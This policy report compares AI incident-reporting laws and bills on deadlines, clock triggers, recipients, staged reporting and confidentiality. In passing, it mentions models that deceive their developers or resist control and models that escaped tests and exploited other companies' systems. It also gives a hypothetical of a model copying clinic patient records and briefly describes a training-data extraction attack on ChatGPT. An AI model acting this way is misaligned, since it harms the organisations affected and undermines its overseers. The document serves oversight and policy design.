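The **AI Incident Reporting Act** would probably require a report within a week, provided the Commerce Department had designated the model. The developer could still argue that 13 successes at a single step do not amount to a capability that could "materially enable" a weapon. That argument would not have mattered under **Executive Order 14110**, which required the developer to hand over the results of such tests however it interpreted them.

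California's planned change would not help in this case if it covered only loss of control, because the developer has full control of the model, which did what its users asked.

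## Setting the deadline

A reporting deadline sets when the clock starts and how much time the developer then has to report. For a dangerous capability, when the clock starts can matter more than the time allowed, because a developer may spend weeks deciding what a test result means. If the clock starts only after that decision, a report that meets a 72-hour deadline can still arrive weeks after the test.

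### What starts the clock

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. The law's reporting section, as published on the legal research site CounselStack, doesn't define the word. The date of discovery is fairly easy to establish when someone finds a stolen file on a stranger's server, but harder when a model has deceived its developer, because the deception counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that it discovered the incident on the day it judged the risk to be materially higher, however long it had known about the deception.

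Under the FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, the reporting period starts when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A developer that has those facts can't gain time by putting off the conclusion. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same words.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, counts the deadline from when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has happened. This wording is similar to the FRONTIER Act's, but read literally it requires somebody at the company to hold the belief. A manager who leaves a worrying test report unread may not hold it yet. A court might reject that excuse, but the FRONTIER Act leaves less room for it.

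New York's law gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting either from "a determination" that it has occurred or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026). The two moments could be weeks apart, and the text doesn't specify which one counts, though adding the words "whichever is earlier" would settle it.

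The US securities rule on cyber incidents starts later than any of these. A listed company must disclose an incident within four business days of finding it material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company makes that finding itself, so it has some control over the date. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) therefore requires companies to decide "without unreasonable delay", and has said that deliberately postponing a board committee's meeting would break this rule. AI developers also leave such decisions to committees, so a law whose deadline ran from a formal finding would need a similar safeguard.

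A law should also specify whose knowledge starts the reporting period. Under the HIPAA health privacy rules, an organisation has discovered a breach as soon as any member of its workforce, other than the person responsible, knows about it or would have known with reasonable diligence. In a European case, staff at Twitter's American parent company had recognised by 3 January 2019 that a software bug might be a reportable breach, but because of a procedural mistake, the data protection officer was not told until 7 January. Twitter notified Ireland's data protection authority the next day. The authority decided that the company should have been aware by 3 January at the latest, and fined it €450,000 for reporting late and keeping poor records.

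### Deadlines for AI developers

| Rule | Clock starts when the developer | First report due | Follow-up | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Discovers the incident | 15 days | Optional | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Optional | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Has facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Optional | Probably starts 1 January 2027 |
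| FRONTIER Act | Has facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Amendments "as necessary" | Bill |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Knows or reasonably believes that reportable activity has occurred | 7 days, or sooner if the Commerce Department requires it | Compulsory | Bill |
| EU code of practice | Becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | At least every four weeks, then a final report | In use, voluntary |

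The Illinois date is an inference. The act postpones its requirements for published safety frameworks and audits until 2028 but sets no later date for incident reports, so the 72-hour deadline probably takes effect with the rest of the law.

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that the EU's AI Act requires reports only "without undue delay". The voluntary code sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A disruption may warrant a shorter deadline than a death because it may still be spreading, and because it can take longer to establish that a model contributed to someone's death.

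These deadlines concern incidents. For a newly discovered capability, Europe has a fixed deadline only for sharing the revised risk report. When a developer learns that a model is more dangerous than it had told the EU's AI Office, the code requires it to revise the report within a reasonable time and share the revision within five business days of confirming it.

The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act also set a 24-hour deadline for reporting an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. But the state laws count stolen weights or loss of control as an incident only if someone is injured. If a developer found that someone had stolen a model and was about to use it in an attack, the 24-hour rule might not apply until the attack had hurt somebody. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by counting the theft itself as an incident.

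The AI Incident Reporting Act would require faster reports of any "imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm", and the Commerce Department would set the time limit. "Ongoing" is a useful addition because a released model that can help people attack industrial systems may pose a continuing danger even if no particular attack is imminent.

### Deadlines for data and security

| Rule | Clock starts when the organisation | First report due | Later reports | Status in December 2026 |
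|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, notice to the authority | Becomes aware of a breach | 72 hours | Further details in phases | In force |
| California's data breach law | Discovers the breach or learns of it from someone else | 30 days | None | In force since January 2026 |
| US securities rule | Finds the incident material | 4 business days | Amendment if details were missing | In force |
| CIRCIA (US critical infrastructure) | Reasonably believes an incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Updates when substantial new information appears | Not yet in force |
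| NIS2 (EU essential services and other important sectors) | Becomes aware of a significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | Final report a month later | In force through national laws |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU makers of digital products) | Becomes aware of an exploited flaw or severe incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | Final report 14 days after a fix is available, or a month after the fuller notice of an incident | Reporting duty in force since September 2026 |

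In February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities endorsed a proposal to lengthen the GDPR deadline to 96 hours, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. The proposal has not become law.

The American rule for critical infrastructure, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), has been delayed for longer. The cybersecurity agency CISA proposed detailed rules in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 legal deadline to finish them. The final version went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

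Many commenters on CISA's proposal wanted it to match other federal reporting rules more closely. AI developers could make the same complaint. If thieves took both model weights and customers' records from a listed company, it might have 72 hours to report the theft in Europe, four business days to tell investors, 30 days to tell Californian customers, and another set of deadlines for the weights. Giving these deadlines the same starting point and length wherever possible would save work during an emergency.

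A federal deadline could also be too long to satisfy some state laws. California, New York and Illinois each let a developer comply by following a federal reporting rule that the state has approved as substantially equivalent to its own or stricter. On timing alone, the AI Incident Reporting Act's seven-day deadline would satisfy California's 15-day standard but might not satisfy the 72-hour standard in New York or Illinois. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would satisfy all three.

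### When does a developer discover a capability?

Data breaches can also be hard to date, since a company may notice strange traffic long before it knows whether anyone took data. But the thief copied the files at a specific time, which the company may eventually find in its logs. A capability often has no such date, so the developer can date only the evidence for it.

Suppose that on day 0 a released model's score on a test of hacking skill jumps from 10 tasks out of 50 to 21. The jump might be real, or it might come from a faulty test, leaked answers or a change in how much computing power the model could use. On day 5 the developer's security experts finish repeating the test and confirm the result. On day 20 the company's safety committee accepts that the model has reached the threshold for a dangerous capability.

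Most of the rules don't require reports of capabilities. The table shows when a report would be due under their time limits if they did, depending on which event starts the count.

| Time allowed | Score jumps (day 0) | Experts confirm (day 5) | Committee accepts (day 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours: early warning under NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act | Day 1 | Day 6 | Day 21 |
| 72 hours: RAISE, SB 315, FRONTIER, GDPR, CIRCIA, and the fuller notice under NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act | Day 3 | Day 8 | Day 23 |
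| 96 hours: GDPR as the Commission proposes | Day 4 | Day 9 | Day 24 |
| 4 business days: US securities rule | Day 6 | Day 11 | Day 26 |
| 7 days: AI Incident Reporting Act | Day 7 | Day 12 | Day 27 |
| 2 to 15 days: EU code of practice | Days 2–15 | Days 7–20 | Days 22–35 |
| 15 days: SB 53 | Day 15 | Day 20 | Day 35 |
| 30 days: California's data breach law | Day 30 | Day 35 | Day 50 |

Under the FRONTIER Act's wording, day 5 is the most natural starting point, so the report would be due on day 8. An official could argue for day 0, since a doubled score is already enough for a reasonable belief. A developer could fairly object if its tests often produced false alarms. In its 2024 proposal, which covers a similar phrase in CIRCIA, CISA expected technical experts rather than executives to do the preliminary analysis, and to finish it in hours rather than days. By that standard, the committee's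 date is irrelevant, and even five days of checking seems slow.

Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, which does list capabilities, the report would probably be due on day 12. The department might require it sooner, because the model is already public and the risk could count as ongoing. Under SB 53's wording, the report could be due on day 20 if the experts "discovered" the capability, or on day 35 if the committee did. A deadline modelled on the securities rule would run from the committee's decision, so the report would be due on day 26.

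Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours brings the report forward by 12 days, while starting the clock with the experts instead of the committee brings it forward by 15 days. With a 72-hour deadline that starts with the committee, the report would arrive on day 23, three days later than with a 15-day deadline that starts with the experts.

### Speed and accuracy

An early report is most valuable when people such as software makers or investigators of stolen weights can use the extra time. A few days matter less if the model is unreleased and only a few employees can use it. But the developer might release it before the report is due, so a law could require the report by the normal deadline or before release, whichever comes first.

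Reporting too early is also a problem, because many of the reports may be false alarms. Suppose, in another invented example, that a developer runs 400 tests in a year on models whose abilities haven't changed, and 5 percent of them show a false jump. That makes 20 false alarms. If five other tests reveal real capabilities and the developer reports every jump on the first day, the authority receives 25 reports, four-fifths of them wrong. Waiting for experts to repeat each test might remove nearly all the false alarms but delay the real reports by five days.

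There is little good evidence on whether tighter deadlines make notices faster or better. Kesari's result on fixed time limits is shaky, and it concerns identity theft rather than the speed or accuracy of companies' notices. California's 30-day limit and the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty are less than a year old.

The securities rule offers a little evidence about the quality of reports. Tech Jacks Solutions compares its four business days with Illinois's 72 hours, but the SEC's deadline starts only after a company has found an incident material. Even so, soon after the rule took effect in December 2023, some companies reported incidents in the section of the form meant for material ones without having decided whether theirs were material. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who then ran the SEC division that oversees company disclosures, encouraged them to use a different section, so that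 investors wouldn't think a company had found an incident material when it was only being cautious. Companies had responded to legal risk by disclosing early, which made the serious disclosures harder to recognise.

Hickman, a lawyer who handles data breaches, welcomed the proposal to extend the GDPR deadline from 72 to 96 hours but expected it to make "very little difference for most companies", because first reports would still contain only a general account (quoted by White & Case, 2026). Companies need longer than either deadline to collect the details. AI developers would probably need longer too. A developer can describe a surprising test score within three days, but it may need weeks to work out how much the model would help a real attacker.

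### Reporting in stages

A law can get much of the benefit of both speed and accuracy by requiring a short first notice and fuller reports later. Under NIS2, for example, an organisation sends a warning within 24 hours, mainly to indicate whether it suspects a crime and whether other countries might be affected. By 72 hours it adds a first assessment of the incident's severity. The final report, a month after that, covers the probable cause and the remedies. If the incident is still going on then, the organisation sends a progress report instead and completes the final one within a month of dealing with it.

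If the reporting period in the invented example started on day 5, NIS2's timetable would require a warning by day 6, a fuller notice by day 8 and a final report by around day 38. The first notice could give the model's name, its old and new scores, whether the public can use it and which safeguards are active. The committee would still have time to consider the evidence properly, and the final report could include its conclusion from day 20.

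The EU's code for AI developers also requires reports in stages. After the first report, a developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require supplements whenever important new information became available. The Commerce Department would have to accept first reports with incomplete facts, and most of the contents would be required only "to the extent known."

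California, New York and Illinois let a developer amend its report but don't require it to. LawAI criticises California's SB 53 for this and adds that the law doesn't authorise the state's emergency office to demand a follow-up or a technical investigation. A developer could therefore lawfully send two vague paragraphs on day 15 and report nothing more.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, but the report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. That is a long time for so little information, and New York requires the same four items within 72 hours. If California wants to keep the 15-day deadline, it could apply it to a second report with test results and causes, and require the current four items within three days.

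A standard form would make short notices more useful. Mascellino reports that CISA introduced a more detailed form on 9 November 2026. It records whether an incident involved malware, hacking, deception of staff or an insider, and describes the attackers' behaviour using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking methods. CISA expects this information to help it recognise when apparently separate incidents belong to one campaign. An AI form could similarly record which test a model passed, what tools it had and how its score compared with the previous model's. Officials could then compare first notices from different developers without waiting for the final reports.

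Staged reporting works only if a developer can correct an early mistake. If the experts in the example had found a faulty test on day 9, the developer should have been able to withdraw its notice with a short explanation. Penalizing every honest mistake would give developers a reason to wait for certainty before reporting. An authority could still act against a developer that knowingly sent a false notice or left one uncorrected.

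LawAI proposes that large developers report on their risks every quarter, including any finding that a model has reached or is likely to reach a dangerous capability. They would also have to update the state within 24 hours "when a risk substantially exceeds the level last reported". This combination suits capabilities well, because officials would already have a baseline and the developer would have to explain only what had changed. But the proposal should make clearer when the 24 hours start. Taken literally, it could start them on the day the risk increased, even if the developer had no way of knowing. In the invented example, counting from the experts' confirmation would make the update due on day 6.

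If the deadline runs from when a developer has a reasonable belief, the developer can still delay it by never finishing its checks. American consumer product law limits such delays with a guideline of 10 working days for an investigation. An AI law could likewise require a first notice within 72 hours of the developer having facts that support a reasonable belief, or within 10 working days of the result that prompted its investigation, whichever is earlier. In the example, the notice would still be due on day 8. If the experts had needed until day 18, the developer would have had to send a notice by day 14, marked as unconfirmed.

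## Choosing who is told

Every AI reporting law and bill compared here sends a developer's first report to a government office. None requires the developer to warn organisations harmed by its model. California's original breach law, by contrast, made companies tell the victims but no regulator. Starting with the government makes sense for a dangerous capability, since most people can do nothing about one. But government offices differ widely in what they can do with a warning, and the texts leave out some of the people best placed to act.

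| | First report goes to | If death or serious injury is imminent | Who else learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency | Officials may forward reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government |
| RAISE Act (New York) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Much the same as California | The office may forward reports to other government bodies |
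| SB 315 (Illinois) | The state's emergency agency and its attorney general | Same as California | Same as California |
| EU AI Act | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No separate recipient | Not specified |
| FRONTIER Act | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | A law enforcement agency | State attorneys general who opt in |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Commerce Department | No separate recipient, but a faster report | Ten congressional leaders; the department may also tell other federal agencies |

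### State offices

Cal OES, which normally coordinates the response to fires and earthquakes, receives AI reports through the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center. The center also offers public bodies free membership of a network that circulates warnings about cyber threats. If a report showed that a model could break into the control systems of water utilities, Cal OES could alert local governments quickly, but it couldn't make the developer act. The recommendations that the Governor of California published in November would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require developers to prepare a verified way of carrying it out.

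The Illinois General Assembly passed a law that requires both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general to review every developer's report. The agency can prepare for an attack, and the attorney general can take the developer to court. New York chose a financial regulator, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the regulator's new office can also make rules. The regulator has required banks to report cyber incidents within 72 hours since 2017, so it has experience supervising reluctant companies, but it has less experience with emergencies. According to IRMI, a publisher of guidance on insurance and risk, the office must consider sending reports to the state attorney general.

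A state can also stop receiving reports. SB 53, as published on Counsel Stack, lets a developer follow a federal rule instead of the state's own, even if the federal rule doesn't require any report to California. If Cal OES approved such a rule, it might hear of an incident only when a federal official chose to pass it on. Illinois has the same provision. Either state could prevent this by approving only federal rules under which it gets a copy of each report.

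### The Commerce Department

A federal department can deal with developers in every state. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would also give the Department of Commerce strong powers to act on what it learns. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its training, release or internal use. An order could cover only certain users or purposes, or last only until the developer added a particular safeguard. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding.

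The bill's incident reports don't cover capabilities, so the secretary would have to learn about a dangerous capability in another way. An independent organisation assessing one of the largest developers would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours if it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. If a smaller company trained an equally dangerous model, nobody would have to alert the secretary.

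The bill would let state attorneys general, but not state emergency offices, opt in to receive the incident reports and quarterly risk summaries. The attorneys general could then sue to enforce the reporting duty. According to Trahan's office, the bill aims to displace the California, New York and Illinois laws, so California's attorney general might receive a report that Cal OES needed. The bill restricts access within the Commerce Department to staff with a specific need to know, but doesn't make clear whether an attorney general could pass a report on. It would be simpler to let each state name the offices that receive copies.

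The AI Incident Reporting Act, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, gives the states no role. It lets Commerce share reports with other federal agencies, including the police and intelligence services. Sharing is optional, even when another agency has the relevant expertise. If a report concerned a biological weapon, the law should require Commerce to tell the health department.

### Law enforcement

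Police are useful when a developer knows that a particular user is planning an attack, because they can guard a likely target, obtain a warrant and preserve evidence, but they are less useful when the danger comes from the model itself. California and Illinois let the developer report to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as a public health department. The FRONTIER Act lets the developer report only to a law enforcement agency.

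The FRONTIER Act is also unclear about whether an emergency requires one report or two. It requires a report to the Under Secretary within 72 hours "except as provided" in the paragraph on imminent danger, which requires a report to law enforcement within 24 hours. A developer could read this to mean that the report to law enforcement replaces the one to the Under Secretary. The Commerce Department would then learn of ordinary incidents but might miss the most urgent ones. California's text is unclear too, because it makes the general duty "subject to" the emergency one. Illinois requires both reports, and other drafters should do the same.

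Police may also want a warning kept quiet, as ChoicePoint said they did after its breach. A short delay can help police catch a thief who has stolen model weights, but the law should set an end date for it and never delay warnings to people who need them to protect themselves.

### Legislators

The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to inform ten members of Congress within 48 hours of receiving a report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. They are the Speaker, the House minority leader, the Senate majority and minority leaders, and six committee chairs. The chairs are those of the House committees on science, on energy and commerce, and on intelligence, and the Senate committees on commerce, on energy, and on intelligence.

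Legislators can ask why the department has done nothing about an attack, and they can change the law, though they can't contain the attack themselves. The list only partly supports this work because it leaves out the homeland security committees and the senior minority member of each committee.

For less urgent matters, the bill gives Commerce 30 days to tell Congress, but the cross-reference covers only supplementary reports. Read literally, the bill would never require Commerce to tell Congress about a first report of a dangerous capability unless the risk was imminent or ongoing or the developer later supplemented the report. This looks like a drafting mistake, and the limit should cover all reports.

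Under the other texts, most legislators would learn of incidents much later. The FRONTIER Act would give Congress and the president a yearly summary from January 2028, with the incidents combined and the developers' names removed, though Congress would also receive every emergency order. California's first summary is due in January 2027 and Illinois's by January 2029. These summaries can show whether incidents are becoming more common, but they arrive too late to help with a particular incident.

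### Organisations that a model has harmed

If a model hacks a company, the company needs to know more urgently than any legislator does. Hugging Face detected the July break-in on its own, but a smaller organisation might not have noticed. The governor's office refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses on other companies' platforms.

Breach law doesn't solve this problem, because it puts the duty to notify people on whoever held the data. Suppose a model breaks out of a test and copies patient records from a clinic. The clinic would have to tell its patients, but only after discovering the breach. The developer may have logs that show which files the model opened. If it doesn't share them, the clinic may not know to warn its patients, who then can't protect themselves.

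A law could require a developer to notify any organisation whose systems its model had entered or damaged without permission. A sensible deadline would be 24 hours after the developer reasonably believes this has happened, because stolen passwords stay dangerous until someone changes them. The notice should explain how the model got in, which accounts it used and what it copied. If the developer couldn't identify the owner from an internet address, it could ask the cybersecurity agency CISA for help. CISA can already subpoena internet providers to identify the owners of vulnerable critical infrastructure, but it would need wider powers to identify a clinic or a small business.

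Developers will worry that notifying a victim amounts to a confession, but that is no reason to leave the victim uninformed. How far anyone should be able to use the notice against the developer is a separate question. Reporting to the government is not a substitute for notifying the victim, because none of the American texts requires the government to pass the warning on.

### Makers of vulnerable software

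Software makers can fix the flaws that a model finds, and Anthropic tried to give them a head start with Claude Mythos Preview. When it announced Project Glasswing in April 2026, the company reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

Anthropic did not make the model generally available at that point. It gave access to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could search their own code for flaws. It told the public what the model could do but withheld details of unfixed flaws. Human experts checked that each flaw was real before Anthropic reported it to the people responsible for the software.

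According to Anthropic, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1 percent of the flaws when it made the announcement. Many maintainers are volunteers, and even a large company needs time to test a fix and persuade customers to install it. Telling the right people first gave them a head start, but they would have needed far longer to finish the work.

Anthropic also chose who got the head start. Its choices were reasonable, since a flaw in Windows or Linux affects far more people than one in an obscure program. But some partners were also Anthropic's customers or investors, and a hospital equipment maker that wasn't on the list had to wait. A law could have CISA choose the first recipients, or at least let it add to the developer's list. Developers should still report individual flaws directly to the software maker, as security researchers normally do, because sending thousands through a government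 office would slow repairs.

### Other developers

Other developers can check their own models for the same capability, or block a trick that defeats similar safeguards. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose deciding who receives information according to its type:

| Type of information | Government | Other developers | Independent experts |
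|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs, model design, current and planned uses | Yes | No | No |
| Risk assessments, incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards and how the company manages risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The division protects commercial secrets while spreading the information that bears most directly on safety, but some information can belong to both categories. For example, a new method of training a model to follow its developer's intentions is a safeguard, but it may also make the model more useful and so be worth hiding from rivals. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge the overlap but don't offer a precise rule for it.

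Kolt and colleagues would share reports only with developers that contribute their own. This would give companies a reason to take part, but it would leave out a newcomer that had never filed a report and might be about to release a model with a flaw others had already reported. If reporting became compulsory, most companies under the same law would qualify to receive reports because they would have to file them. A serious warning should also go to developers that haven't contributed, provided they can keep it secure. Kolt did this work at Google DeepMind, which would receive such reports, though the proposal would also oblige the company to share its own findings.

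### A clearing house

Policy researchers proposed a more flexible arrangement in 2024, based on the way security experts handle software flaws. A central office, called the coordinator, would receive evidence of dangerous capabilities and decide who needed it:

1. A developer, government tester or outside researcher finds evidence of a dangerous capability and sends it to the coordinator. Some reports are compulsory and others voluntary.
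2. The coordinator assesses how serious and urgent the report is, using terms that developers and agencies have agreed on.
3. It passes important reports to a group of agencies responsible for that kind of risk. Each group has a lead agency.
4. The agencies and companies that can reduce the danger analyse the report and respond. An agency might protect a power grid, a developer might add a safeguard, and a company that rents out computing power might tighten its security.
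5. The public learns of the capability later, after these defenders have had as much time as possible to prepare.

Developers and agencies could still talk to each other directly. If a hacking skill were discovered before a model's release, the coordinator might help agencies use the model to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. If someone had made a freely available biological design tool more dangerous, the coordinator couldn't recall the copies, but it could track further improvements while health agencies worked on countermeasures.

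The main advantage over fixed categories is that the coordinator can decide whom to tell in each case. Kolt and colleagues would send evidence of a dangerous biological capability to participating rivals and experts as well as the government. A coordinator could instead tell DNA manufacturers and a few health officials first, and tell other developers only if their models were likely to have the same capability.

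A clearing house would depend on other agencies to act on the reports it received. CISA is an obvious lead for hacking, and health agencies could handle biological risks. But no agency has clear responsibility for models that deceive their developers or resist control, so the clearing house could be left with a serious report that no agency considered its job. Congress would have to name a lead agency for each risk when it set up the clearing house. It would also have to protect the clearing house well, because a collection of reports on unfixed dangers would attract foreign spies.

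The two proposals could be combined. The law could set default recipients for each type of report, as Kolt and colleagues suggest, and let a coordinator add or remove recipients when it had a good reason. Routine reports could then be sent without waiting for a decision.

### Business customers and the public

Business customers can protect themselves by limiting what a model may do, so they need a warning too. SB 1386 offers a precedent, since it required a company that held data on behalf of another to tell the data's owner about a breach immediately. The GDPR has a similar rule. The EU's AI Act also requires developers to give companies that build on their models up-to-date documentation of what the models can and can't do.

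A notice to thousands of customers will soon become public, so it should focus on what they need to do. A customer can switch off a model's access to email, for example, without knowing the prompt that makes the model misbehave.

The public is usually the wrong group to tell first about a dangerous capability, but people should hear about faults that affect them directly, such as a chatbot giving false medical advice or revealing private conversations. An AI authority could have the power to order developers to notify customers or the public, much as data protection authorities can under the GDPR. This would avoid many alarming announcements without leaving the decision entirely to the developer.

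### Reports from outside researchers

Outsiders who find a dangerous capability usually have to work out for themselves whom to tell. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues discovered that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it reproduce parts of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing, as security researchers often do with software flaws. Less experienced researchers might not know this custom, and some would fear a lawsuit for breaking the company's terms of service.

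*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) makes three proposals. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form, so that a developer could reproduce each flaw and judge its importance. Developers would run disclosure programmes covering a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed the rules. A shared system would pass reports to everyone affected. This system resembles the clearing house, except that the reports would come from researchers instead of developers.

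Current law does little of this. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes developers publish a way for people to contact them, but it doesn't require them to reply. Anyone can report an incident to Cal OES, which must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. The FRONTIER Act makes the same distinction, and the AI Incident Reporting Act provides no channel for the public. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would have the standards agency NIST, in consultation with CISA, create and run a voluntary national programme and database for AI flaws.

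Even without a new channel, a researcher's report to a developer can start the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour clock if the evidence supports a reasonable belief that a reportable event has occurred. The developer can't wait until it has reproduced the finding itself. A law could strengthen this by requiring developers to acknowledge outside reports within a few days and keep a dated record of them. A researcher who received no useful answer could then go to the authority, which should have to read any report that a developer had ignored.

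### Whether the recipients can cope

Data protection authorities receive more breach reports than their staff can follow up. European authorities received an average of 443 notifications a day (about 160,000 a year), up 22 percent from a year earlier, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey* (2026). Ireland's authority, which supervises many American technology companies, received 7,781 valid notifications in 2024, and about half concerned letters or emails sent to the wrong person.

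Most such notifications need little more than a check that the organisation has dealt with the mistake, but serious ones can take years. Facebook told the Irish authority in September 2018 that attackers had exploited a flaw affecting about 29 million accounts, and the authority announced a fine of €251 million in December 2024. The size of the fine may have encouraged other companies to be careful, but a decision that slow would come too late to help contain a dangerous model.

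AI offices will receive far fewer reports, but each could take much more work. If an office receives 520 a year, as in the earlier estimate, and each takes two hours to read, reading them takes 1,040 hours, less than one full-time job. If one report in ten needs three specialists for two weeks, the investigations take another 12,480 hours. At 1,600 working hours per person a year, the office needs between eight and nine people, nearly all of them to investigate. Doubling the share of reports that need an investigation would raise the number to about 16.

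An office therefore has to decide quickly which reports deserve that effort. In their November report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count this triage among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. SB 53 sets no deadline for Cal OES's reviews and no order of priority. Michael Chen, one of the Carnegie report's writers, has since joined the office, so it has at least begun to bring in specialists.

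A sensible system would prioritize reports of harm that could still grow and that someone outside the company could reduce. A stolen model that its developer is still tracing would come before a model that deceived its developer last month and has since gone offline, even if the deception was more surprising. The deception might deserve a longer investigation later, because it could reveal a fault that other models share.

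Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient needs secure systems, technical knowledge, the authority and resources to respond, and independence. Few offices have all four. An intelligence agency can protect secrets but may want to use a hacking capability instead of helping companies defend against it. An emergency office has less reason to use the capability but may not understand the report. Kolt and colleagues suggest sending different information to different agencies. This would help only if each agency had staff ready to receive it.

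The two federal bills would give the Commerce Department different ways to find out more. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, it could subpoena witnesses and documents, inspect records and investigate abroad. But the subpoena and inspection powers cover only material relevant to whether someone has complied with the reporting law. A developer that had filed a complete report on time could argue that the department had no right to demand more information about why its model had escaped. Extending those powers to cover the causes of an incident would close this gap.

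The FRONTIER Act's reporting provisions include no subpoena power. The Under Secretary could instead order an extra independent assessment after an incident and see the unredacted results. Such an assessment might produce better technical evidence than a subpoena, but only the largest developers would be subject to it. For the others, the government would largely depend on what they chose to put in their reports.

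Illinois has the clearest plan for paying its staff. It requires large developers to share the cost of administering the law, including any deficit from earlier years. The FRONTIER Act would also charge them a fee, but only enough to cover registering them. Neither federal bill sets aside money for reviewing reports, so a new reporting duty could increase the Commerce Department's work without increasing its staff.

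The reviewing office should also have a secure basis in law. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government created in 2022 to investigate major hacks, had no subpoena power and no statute of its own. In January 2025 the administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. An AI office that existed only by executive order could be closed just as easily, leaving no experienced staff to read the reports developers still had to file.

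### Notice across borders

None of the American laws and bills requires anyone to tell a foreign government. California can forward a report to the federal government, and the AI Incident Reporting Act lets the Commerce Department share one with other agencies, but the bill defines "agency" to include only US government bodies. If an American model broke into a German hospital's computers, the German government might learn of it only from the hospital.

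The EU handles this better for ordinary cyberattacks. Its NIS2 cybersecurity rules require national authorities to inform other member states affected by an incident. Wider agreements cover nuclear accidents and disease. A 1986 convention, adopted after Chernobyl, requires governments to notify countries that radiation might reach. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must tell the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency.

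Both agreements place the duty on governments, so a developer would need to report only to its own national authority. But governments have reasons to stay silent. A country that reports an outbreak risks restrictions on travel and trade, and one that reports a new hacking capability may lose a secret advantage or encourage others to steal the model that has it.

Notice of incidents would therefore be easier to negotiate than notice of capabilities. Britain has proposed an agreement that could include both. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover the disclosure of risks and incidents, human oversight and independent checks. Each government could begin by naming an office that answers at any hour and promising to warn another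 country within a day of learning that a model had harmed someone there. For capabilities, governments could first agree to share defensive advice, such as which software to update, without revealing everything the model could do.

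## Keeping hazardous details confidential

The details that prove a model has a dangerous capability may also help someone use that capability. A developer can reduce this risk by writing its report in three versions: a public statement that the hazard exists, a summary for people who can reduce it, and a technical file for a few specialists. California's SB 53 and the two federal bills mostly keep the whole report from the public, and none of them requires separate versions.

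Breach notices rarely reveal hazardous details. If a company tells customers that a thief has their card numbers, other thieves learn nothing they can use. Describing an unrepaired flaw in the company's systems would be riskier, but customers don't need that description to protect themselves. The US securities rule on cyber incidents lets companies leave out technical details if disclosing them would hamper the response.

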